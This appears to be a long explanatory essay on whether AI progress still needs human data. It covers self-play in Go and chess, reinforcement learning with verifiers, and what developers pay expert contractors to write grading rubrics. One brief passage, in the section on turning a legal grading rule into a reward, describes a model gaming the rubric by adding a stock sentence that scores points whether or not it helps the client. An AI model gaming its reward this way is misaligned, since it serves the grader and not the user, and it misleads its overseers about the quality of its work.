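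Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from computation. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network playing without lookahead had a rating of 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Lookahead therefore gives the network better examples than it could produce by itself, and the network learns from them in training.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The new program also had a better network design, worth about 1,200 Elo points in the team's tests, so this result alone doesn't prove that human games were unnecessary. The team therefore trained the same network to predict human moves instead. That version was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

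A longer run of 40 days produced the version of AlphaGo Zero that played AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning method but began with human games and kept the hand-designed features. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online but lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Human input may have held Master back, although the match can't separate the effect of the games from that of the features.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, which isn't true of every game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption too, and used almost identical settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero had played about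 four times as many training games, so the match shows that a program can do without the symmetries, but not that removing them helped.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, no longer used the rules of the game to look ahead. Instead, it learned from its own games to predict the results of a move.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Nothing yet | Human games, hand-designed features, rules, program design | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
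| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and hand-designed features | Rules, board symmetries, program design | Beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 and Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Board symmetries | Rules, program design | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| MuZero | Rules during lookahead | A game that reports legal moves and results, program design | Matched AlphaZero at board games and learned 57 Atari video games |

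People also chose the games. But these remaining human contributions would not give anyone outside DeepMind leverage, because nobody owns the rules of chess and the company's own staff designed the programs.

Board games suit this method unusually well. A computer can simulate them perfectly and very quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. A program can also score every finished game. In Go, the usual scoring rules don't always give a clear answer if play stops before the players have settled who controls each area, so the team used a version that does.

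### Reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers

A system can learn Go through self-play from the start because even a random game has a winner. With random text, though, a verifier would almost never have a success to reward. A model choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token line of code about once in 10^50 attempts. Language-model developers get round this by starting with a base model, whose attempts are at least plausible.

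Developers can then use automatic verifiers, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as removing the need for human feedback. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can also reward valid proofs or good results in a simulator, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

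One common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct attempts and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

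DeepSeek used this method for the best-known ablation of human demonstrations in a language model. In January 2025 it described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no demonstrations of reasoning in between. Simple rules set the rewards by checking the answers and the format. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or from about 5 to about 21 of the 30 problems. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score reached 86.7%.

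The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, although nobody had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek added a few thousand demonstrations to help fix this in its main model, R1. So the demonstrations were more useful for making the answers readable than for making them correct.

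People still wrote most of the 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model, as well as many of the problems and answers R1-Zero trained on. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in the pretraining text included answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have seen something like the reasoning R1-Zero seemed to develop by itself. The experiment shows that a developer can skip a stage of human demonstrations if the base model is good enough, but not that a model can learn to reason without human examples.

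### Does this training add abilities?

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether reinforcement learning had taught models like this anything new. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then for a single problem

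$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 5% of the time. The trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, which makes them far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both could make many attempts, often hundreds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites further work showing that base models can already backtrack and check their answers.

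Allowing a very large number of attempts can make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get at least one correct answer on 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues knew about this risk, so they read some of the successful solutions and found valid reasoning. They also tested programming, where lucky guesses are much rarer. Guessing therefore does not fully explain their finding, but a pass@1024 score on a test with short numerical answers is weak evidence by itself.

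Other researchers found that longer training can add abilities. In ProRL, published in May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already been trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the experiment didn't begin with human text alone.

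*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both results could be right. It argues that training makes a model better at small steps it can already do, and that these steps combine into solutions the base model could not reach. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 12% of the time. A million attempts would probably produce a solution from the base model, so someone could say it already had the ability, but at one cent an attempt, each success would cost about $10,000.

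Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call an ability that a model almost never shows. The rest affects how much bargaining power people have. If reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more reliable, developers will need new demonstrations whenever the base model lacks a skill, and people who have that skill can sell those demonstrations. If training can build new skills out of old ones, demonstrations of the component steps may be enough, and developers are more likely to have those already. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested several explanations on hard competition problems, and its subtitle puts the answer somewhere in between: "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make."

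### Systems that set their own problems

R1-Zero still needed problems and answers from outside. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that need with a method called Absolute Zero. A single model wrote small programming puzzles and then tried to solve them, for example by predicting a program's output or working out which input would produce a given output. The computer ran the program to check the answer.

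Training also rewarded the model for writing puzzles that were hard but not impossible, because it could otherwise have earned rewards by solving trivial puzzles of its own. The reward for writing a puzzle was 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it, or zero if none did. For example, a puzzle that the model solved once in four attempts earned 0.75, and one that it always solved earned zero.

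The method improved a 7-billion-parameter model by about 10 percentage points on average across mathematics and programming tests. A similar 3-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained about 13. Models that already know more seem to gain more from setting their own problems. All three were Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. "Zero data" in the paper's title therefore means no human-written problems or solutions after pretraining.

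R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in August 2025, worked in ordinary language instead of code. One copy of a base model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each one several times, and the most common answer became the answer to train on. This removed the outside verifier too, so the models also trained on majority answers that were wrong. As the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, though the models still improved over those rounds. Absolute Zero could avoid this decline in accuracy because running a program gives the correct output however hard the puzzle is.

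Later systems have extended the idea to other kinds of work, often by using human material again. In December 2025 researchers at Meta trained a model to put bugs into existing software projects and then repair them. In January 2026 another Meta team introduced Dr. Zero, which writes questions for itself and answers them using a search engine. Nobody had to write the tasks, but people had written the software and many of the pages that the search engine returned. A developer can do this with material it already holds, so the people who wrote that material still have nothing to withhold. Where no such material or verifier exists, the developer may have to pay experts for tasks and grading rules.

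### A proof with "no human input"

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder case for anyone who thinks human knowledge sets a limit on AI. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) settled a central question in computer science. A 3-SAT problem consists of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ steps, which is more than a billion for 30 variables.

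Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that, although better methods existed, the standard hypothesis was that the time for the worst cases must grow exponentially. Under this hypothesis, there is some $c > 0$ for which every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest problems. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. However small $c$ is, the algorithm needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

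An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with, in Anthropic's words, "no human input". It produced 14 million tokens of output in the process, about as much text as a hundred long books. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. OpenAI's model reached a similar result at about the same time.

The proof shows that a model trained on human text can go beyond what any human knew, although some people argue that a system that learns by predicting what people write can never do better than the people it learned from. AlphaGo Zero had already gone beyond human knowledge of Go, but it learned without human examples and knew nothing else. The Claude model surpassed human experts on a problem they had posed and studied for decades.

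But "no human input" describes only the search for the algorithm. People had written the model's pretraining text, posed the problem, and developed the theory around the problem. The paper lists 92 references. The model may not have needed all of them, because authors often add references when they write up a result, and Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. To find out what the model needed, someone would have to retrain it without the relevant papers, or only on text from before 1970, and see how far it got.

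An earlier result from 2026 shows in more detail what people contribute. Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude found a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. After the model's first 650 ideas failed, he told it to try again. It spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's proofs.

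After that, he mostly offered encouragement, such as telling Claude to "keep going", although this seems to have helped it get past its initial doubts. A short program could send the same messages. Claude also downloaded 54 papers that people had already written to check that its result was new, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, which served to convince people that the proof was right. Where a proof checker can do that job, a developer can generate new mathematics, verify it, and train on it without a mathematician's help.

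This gives mathematicians a weak bargaining position over training data, even though their published work may have been indispensable. The same argument doesn't directly apply to fields like counselling, because no program can check whether advice was good.

### The era of experience

Some researchers want AI to learn from its own actions in fields like that too. In April 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, summarises the essay's claim as a shift from learning only from human data to learning through a system's own interactions.

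Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people limits what a system can learn, because developers are using up the best human data, and that data can't include theorems or treatments that no one has discovered yet. They argue that a system should instead learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience, by taking actions and being rewarded according to the results. For example, a system helping someone get fitter could learn from that person's heart rate and sleep instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice.

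Silver and Sutton's example of the change is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. People wrote only about 0.1% of the total. But AlphaProof needed those human proofs to get started, so it only shows that a system can continue learning without people. Silver and Sutton also leave people in charge of setting goals, such as getting fitter.

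Sutton goes further and rejects much of the synthetic data described earlier. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of…*, he says developers can't make synthetic data "for other people's minds" and any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the real thing. He also objects that a person has to decide which synthetic data to generate, so human judgement still limits the system.

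He distrusts simulations because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is larger than any system that tries to learn it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* adds that this is true however large the system is, because the system is part of the world. A model therefore can't learn everything in advance and has to keep learning while it works. AlphaZero doesn't contradict this, because the rules of chess describe everything that can happen on the board.

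The Next Web points out that the case against synthetic data is weaker in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. The experiments on rewriting also showed that synthetic text can help even when it adds little information about the world. Sutton's argument is stronger for subjects like what makes a particular customer angry. A model can invent a thousand angry customers, but the developer can't tell how realistic they are without data from real ones.

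Learning from experience can also be slow. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton on his podcast, notes that a language model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn from a single result at the end. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, and only about half a bit if the model succeeds one time in ten. Patel thinks animals learn much faster because they also learn from everything they observe along the way. Sutton's proposed design includes a part that learns this way, by predicting the results of actions. MuZero did something similar in games, but games are far simpler than an office or a hospital.

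If Silver and Sutton are right, people who write text will have less to sell, but people who interact with AI systems might have more. A system that learns to teach from experience needs students, and one that learns medicine that way needs patients. Those students and patients would be contributors and could refuse to take part. How much a refusal would hinder the developer depends on how easily it could replace them.

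### Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and the search for a general system

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to put these ideas into practice. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and aims to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the level of top players in the video game StarCraft II.

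Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it agreed in June to use Google's data centres. The investment shows that people with money take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Sutton calls current methods "weak and inefficient". He and Javed want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Next Web reports a timetable of five to ten years. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data and that the venture is still in its earliest stages.

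Oak Lab's design would change the argument about stock and flow, because a developer that stores no data has no archive that contributors could ask it to delete, but also can't go back to old data when new experience stops. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models are about a quarter of intelligence. Even on that estimate, a system built only from experience would have to learn that quarter some other way.

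The closest thing to a general system trained without human text may be a set of game-playing agents that DeepMind described in 2021. The agents learned without human demonstrations in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that automatically generated landscapes and goals. After millions of different tasks, they had a broad set of skills and could attempt games they had never seen, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, without further training. But they couldn't read, write or do mathematics, and people had built the world and decided what kinds of goals it could contain.

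In a convincing test for Ineffable Intelligence or Oak Lab, a system would start with random parameters, use no component that had learned from human text, and end up able to do useful work it had never practised. Language would be the difficult part, because a system can learn that "dog" is the English word for a dog only from people or from something they have left behind. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard opening sequences because they follow from the rules of Go, but no rule of nature determines English words. An existing library would be enough to learn them from, so nobody would have to write anything new.

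## How to find where developers still pay for human work

Most of the experiments so far used games, small models, or models whose developers publish their methods. Outsiders can't remove an input from the best commercial models and retrain them, but they can look at what the developers buy. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on experts' work presumably expects to lose more without it, and it knows its models better than outsiders do.

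Spending is still imperfect evidence of need. It leaves out data that developers get for free, such as most web pages. It also reflects buyers' expectations, which may be wrong, and some buyers may purchase data mainly because their rivals did. A price is only a lower limit on what something is worth to the person paying it. Changes in spending are more informative. If developers stop paying for a task, they have probably found a cheaper way to do it, and whatever they pay for instead is probably something they can't yet automate well.

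### From ratings to grading rules

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Ranking saves time, because a single ranking of nine answers settles 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score $r$ so that the formula

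$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

came close to the contractors' real choices. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer A.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained on this small group's work, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the largest InstructGPT, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

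By the end of that year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI, a method that does without many of the human ratings. People wrote 16 short principles about what makes an answer harmful. A model criticised its own answers against a principle, rewrote them, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. It also compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, producing about 183,000 comparisons without a human rater. The team still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, and people still judged the finished models.

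A developer can have a model use a written principle to judge as many pairs of answers as the budget allows, whereas each human rating covers only one pair. The developer therefore needs fewer people to judge answers, but someone still has to write the principle.

Developers have since extended this to professional work. Automatic verifiers helped models improve quickly at programming, but no program can check whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write strict standards for such work, according to *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that also appeared in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026). The reporter interviewed more than 30 of these professionals.

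Some workers write grading rules, and others check the rules or apply them to a chatbot's answers. Some write the ideal answer to a request, then explain how they reached it in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that the model can imitate the reasoning. Developers sometimes want only tasks that their current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". These can be hard to find because the tasks a model fails aren't always the ones people find difficult. A model that answers advanced physics questions may still recommend changing trains between two lines that never meet.

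The most elaborate projects simulate a workplace. A group of consultants, bankers or lawyers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat, and acts out a business project until it has produced a hundred or more files. In one example, an invented mining company is deciding whether to go into data centres. A different group then uses the files to set tasks that a model can't do, and writes grading rules for them. One worker recalled spending 16-hour days making the files.

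### How a grading rule becomes a reward

Suppose a Texas company asks whether it can stop a former engineer from joining a competitor. The engineer signed a non-compete clause in Texas but now lives and works in California. A developer wants its model to write a good memo on the question, so it pays a lawyer to write this grading rule:

| What the memo does | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that California law makes most non-compete clauses void | 3 |
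| Says that California applies this even to a clause signed in another state | 2 |
| Warns that a Texas court might still enforce the clause | 3 |
| Explains that the engineer must still protect the company's trade secrets | 2 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −5 |

A second model, the grader, reads each memo and decides which lines apply. The memo's reward is its point total divided by 10, the maximum, with negative totals counted as zero. In this example, the model writes four memos, and GRPO, the training method described earlier, converts their rewards into training scores.

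| Memo | What the grader finds | Reward | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything except the warning about Texas | 0.7 | +0.29 |
| B | All four good points and an invented case | 0.5 | −0.48 |
| C | Only the basic point about California law | 0.3 | −1.26 |
| D | All four good points and no invented case | 1.0 | +1.45 |

Training makes memos like D more likely and memos like C less likely. Memo B contains more correct law than memo A, but the lawyer decided that its invented case outweighed that. The developer is paying for this sort of judgement as well as legal knowledge. The California statute is public, but lawyers seldom write down how much each mistake matters.

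If the lawyer worked for three hours at $400 an hour, the rule cost $1,200. A developer that uses it to grade 1,000 memos pays $1.20 per memo for the lawyer's work, plus the cost of running the grader. Paying a lawyer to spend 15 minutes grading each memo would cost $100,000. The developer still depends on a lawyer, but for three hours of work instead of 250.

A rule like this stops being useful once every memo scores 1.0, because the model learns nothing more from the task. This helps explain why developers ask for tasks that stump the model. The model may also learn to put a stock sentence about trade secrets into every memo about an employee, because the sentence scores points whether or not the client needs it. Someone then has to notice the problem and change the rule.

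### What developers pay, and to whom

The best-documented seller of this work is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information reported on its finances in July 2026, and 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises the figures in Chinese. Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million. About 91% of that came from model developers, and about two thirds, or roughly $409 million, went to contractors. Revenue here includes the contractors' share, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained, so it is a fair measure of what customers spend.

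Doubling the half-year figure gives about $1.2 billion a year, but Mercor was growing fast. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue (revenue over a short period, scaled up to a year) passed $2 billion in June. Contractors' pay offers a rough check. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If contractors' pay is still two thirds of revenue, customers are paying about $2.2 billion a year, which fits the June figure.

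In November, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody announced an investment that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. A valuation is weaker evidence than revenue that developers need human work, because investors are betting on future sales. They may also expect Mercor to sell something other than human work, such as the simulated office software it acquired with the startup Deeptune in July.

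The high hourly rates in headlines don't show what most contractors earn. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that recruiters offer civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour, condensed-matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher pay. But $4 million a day shared among 30,000 people is about $133 each, which a lawyer paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Most contractors must either earn far less per hour or get very few hours.

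Even if developers actually pay lawyers $400 an hour, that doesn't prove the lawyers have leverage. Lawyers can earn good money from clients, so a developer has to offer comparable pay to get any of their time. The rate therefore reflects lawyers' other options as much as the developer's need. A rate well above what the same people can earn elsewhere would be better evidence.

Mercor's rivals are also large. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Surge AI's 2024 revenue at over $1 billion and Scale AI's at $870 million. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Another supplier, Snorkel AI, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

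*The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025. OpenAI then stopped using Scale because a competitor owned nearly half of it. SiliconANGLE suggests that customers leaving Scale may have contributed to Mercor's growth. If so, those developers needed the work but could get it elsewhere. According to TBPN Digest, Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale and still overtook it, so some buyers apparently thought better data was worth a lot more money.

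Developers don't necessarily pay for the knowledge that is hardest to replace. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests of AI systems to the 18,797 tasks in the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. Only 924 tasks had at least five test questions, and Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The tests cover lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Tasks were more likely to have tests if they belonged to an occupation with a large total wage bill.

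If spending on training data follows the same pattern, developers spend where automation would save the most in wages. So a court clerk may know things no one has written down and still get no offers from them. Mercor sells tests like these, so it has an interest in finding gaps. It acknowledges that a list of only 29 makes coverage look lower than it is.

### Does Mercor spend more on machines than on people?

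Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends "3x as much on inference as on employee salaries". Inference means running a trained AI model. The comparison could give the impression that machines now do most of the work at a company known for selling human expertise.

But the experts are contractors, so their pay isn't part of employee salaries. The half-year accounts roughly show the real proportions. After paying contractors $409 million, Mercor had about $205 million left for everything else. Even if it had spent all of that on inference and salaries, in Foody's ratio of three to one, inference would have cost about $154 million, or 38% of what contractors received. To spend more, Mercor would have had to use its investors' money.

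Foody's figure does show that AI has taken over some of the work of recruiting and managing experts. For example, Mercor uses a model to interview applicants. A developer can therefore buy the same amount of expert work with fewer recruiters and managers.

### Recordings that never appear on an invoice

Some human data has no price because the developer collects it from its own employees. Meta was already paying its staff when it recorded their keystrokes and screens, so its extra spending was on software and storage. The programme also led to a leak and a protest, and Meta later suspended it. Revenue at companies like Mercor doesn't measure how useful such recordings are.

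An analyst might open last year's spreadsheet, copy a formula, notice that it refers to the wrong month, and check the correct figure with a colleague. The finished spreadsheet shows only the right number, but a model trained on a recording of the work can also learn where the analyst looked and how they found the mistake.

Simulated workplaces can partly replace recordings of human work. Foody says that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise in. Unlike a recording, a simulated accounting program can be restarted thousands of times, and the developer can check the result each time. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of. Real offices have unhelpful file names and customers who change their minds, so recordings may still be worth having even after the software becomes easy to imitate.

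If the employer owns the recordings, though, even very valuable ones give the person at the keyboard nothing to sell.

### What a small bill can mean

The sums that developers pay for human work look small compared with what the industry spends on computing. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or roughly $740 billion in total. Mercor's $1.2 billion is about 0.16% of that total, and the $2 billion rate it reached in June is about 0.27%.

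This compares one supplier with four companies that are mostly not its main customers. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the four, although Alphabet's Google DeepMind does buy from Mercor. The four companies also build data centres for many purposes other than training models. A better comparison would be between a single developer's spending on human data and its own spending on computing. But the gap is so wide that this would probably still show far more spending on computing. Even if developers' total spending on human work were ten times Mercor's June rate, it would be $20 billion, less than 3% of the four companies' planned spending.

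A small bill for human work may mean that the work matters little, or that it matters a great deal but many people can supply it cheaply. Suppose a legal program would earn its developer $50 million a year with lawyers' grading rules and $30 million without them, so the rules are worth $20 million a year. If 100 lawyers write them for $10,000 each, the bill is only $1 million. A lawyer who asks for more loses the job to one of the thousands of others who could do it.

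The bill would be the same $1 million if the rules added only $1.1 million to the developer's income, so the lawyers can't tell from the bill which situation they are in. They would find out if everyone able to write the rules refused at once, because the developer would then lose either $20 million a year or very little.

The human demonstrations and rankings used to train InstructGPT were cheap and important. But GPT-3 had never learned to follow instructions, so it was much easier to improve than a model is now. The next thousand grading rules may add less than those first demonstrations and rankings did.

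Interruptions in supply can help separate the two explanations, provided the buyer has no other supplier. Mercor suffered a security breach in March 2026, and Meta paused its work with the company. Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost a customer because of the breach, and Meta had not returned by late July. That shows Meta could manage without Mercor, but not that it could manage without experts, since it owned nearly half of Scale and could hire people through other companies.

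### What working conditions show about dependence

Working conditions are also evidence of how much developers and workers need each other. *You Could Be Next* follows Katya, a content marketer who lost work to AI and then found a job through Mercor writing requests, ideal answers and grading rules. She liked the job, which paid well, and was counting on the money to rent a flat. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a manager told the group it was over.

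On a later, almost identical project, Katya had to write tasks that the model failed, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone the reporter interviewed said that work at Mercor was getting harder, with tighter deadlines and lower pay. A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. New recruits replaced people who couldn't keep up. Chris, a television writer, was so worried about being replaced that he turned off the time-tracking software and worked unpaid.

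AI Productivity describes a similar case on a larger scale. Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people, and offered lower hourly pay on the project that replaced it. The company said the new work would be steadier and would let people work more hours.

A buyer that urgently needed particular people would usually pay to keep them available, as a hospital pays a surgeon to be on call. Sudden cancellations suggest that these customers could do without the project, or were confident they could find workers again later. But most of the workers couldn't easily replace the income.

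But this is evidence about individuals. If enough people are looking for work, a company can treat every one of them badly even when it couldn't survive without them as a group. The supply of workers is large. Foody claims Mercor has a network of more than five million experts, which is over 160 for each of the 30,000 contractors it pays. Many of those people may be inactive or have the wrong skills, but Mercor can also draw on a weak job market. In August 2025 the careers site Handshake had 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and 26% more applications per posting.

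The workers also have very little information about the developer. Managers refer to it only as "the client", and projects have code names. Workers who guess who the client is may not tell anyone, including their colleagues. This makes it very hard for them to estimate how much a refusal would harm the developer, so a specialist with rare skills might have real bargaining power without knowing it.

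These accounts come mostly from people at one company, and those with complaints may be more willing to speak to a reporter. A person can lose a project without warning even though demand for the work is rising. PYMNTS reports that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

Some of what developers buy as human work is partly done by AI. Data companies forbid contractors to use AI because customers are paying for a person's own judgement. The retail expert broke that rule under pressure from shorter deadlines. She asked two chatbots how to change a task so that they would fail it, then asked another whether the result sounded as if AI had written it. If many contractors do this, developers get less human work than their spending suggests.

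Mercor depends on a few developers for nearly all its revenue. It is trying to sell to banks and other large companies, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* says Mercor also hopes to win Chinese developers as customers. Mercor told investors it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors' pay makes up most of those costs, so their share of each dollar customers spend would have to fall from about 67 cents to 44 cents or less.

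## How to judge whether the need will last

Mercor's forecast for 2030 assumes that developers will still be paying for human work then. Past spending can't show whether they will, because a future system may learn the same skill from far fewer examples or get them from somewhere else. Forethought makes the fullest case that the need will fade in its September 2026 analysis, the source of the division of shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. Forethought accepts that AI will run short of human data but argues that this will matter less than people expect.

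Forethought divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers carry on much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software very quickly while the number of chips barely grows. In the third, AI learns the jobs of the wider economy. The table gives Forethought's view of each shortage in each phase.

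| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces those gains | Serious if skills from reinforcement learning transfer poorly |
| Rapid self-improvement of software | Not significant | Harder to improve above human level | New techniques arrive with no human literature |
| Spread through the economy | Small, because AI will learn as efficiently as people | Small, for the same reason | AI lacks data on most jobs at first, but gets it quickly in competitive industries |

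Forethought thinks a long delay is most plausible in the first phase. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for every part of the work. They could do much of this with their own staff, so a shortage of this data would not help most contributors.

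Forethought dismisses the need for more data in the second phase because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data. Researchers need to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same text in each one. The weak point in this argument is what people have counted as software progress. Forethought thinks a large part of the measured gains may have come from better data, much of it from people. Anyone who extends the past trend may therefore be assuming that people will keep supplying better data.

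### Data better than any person could make

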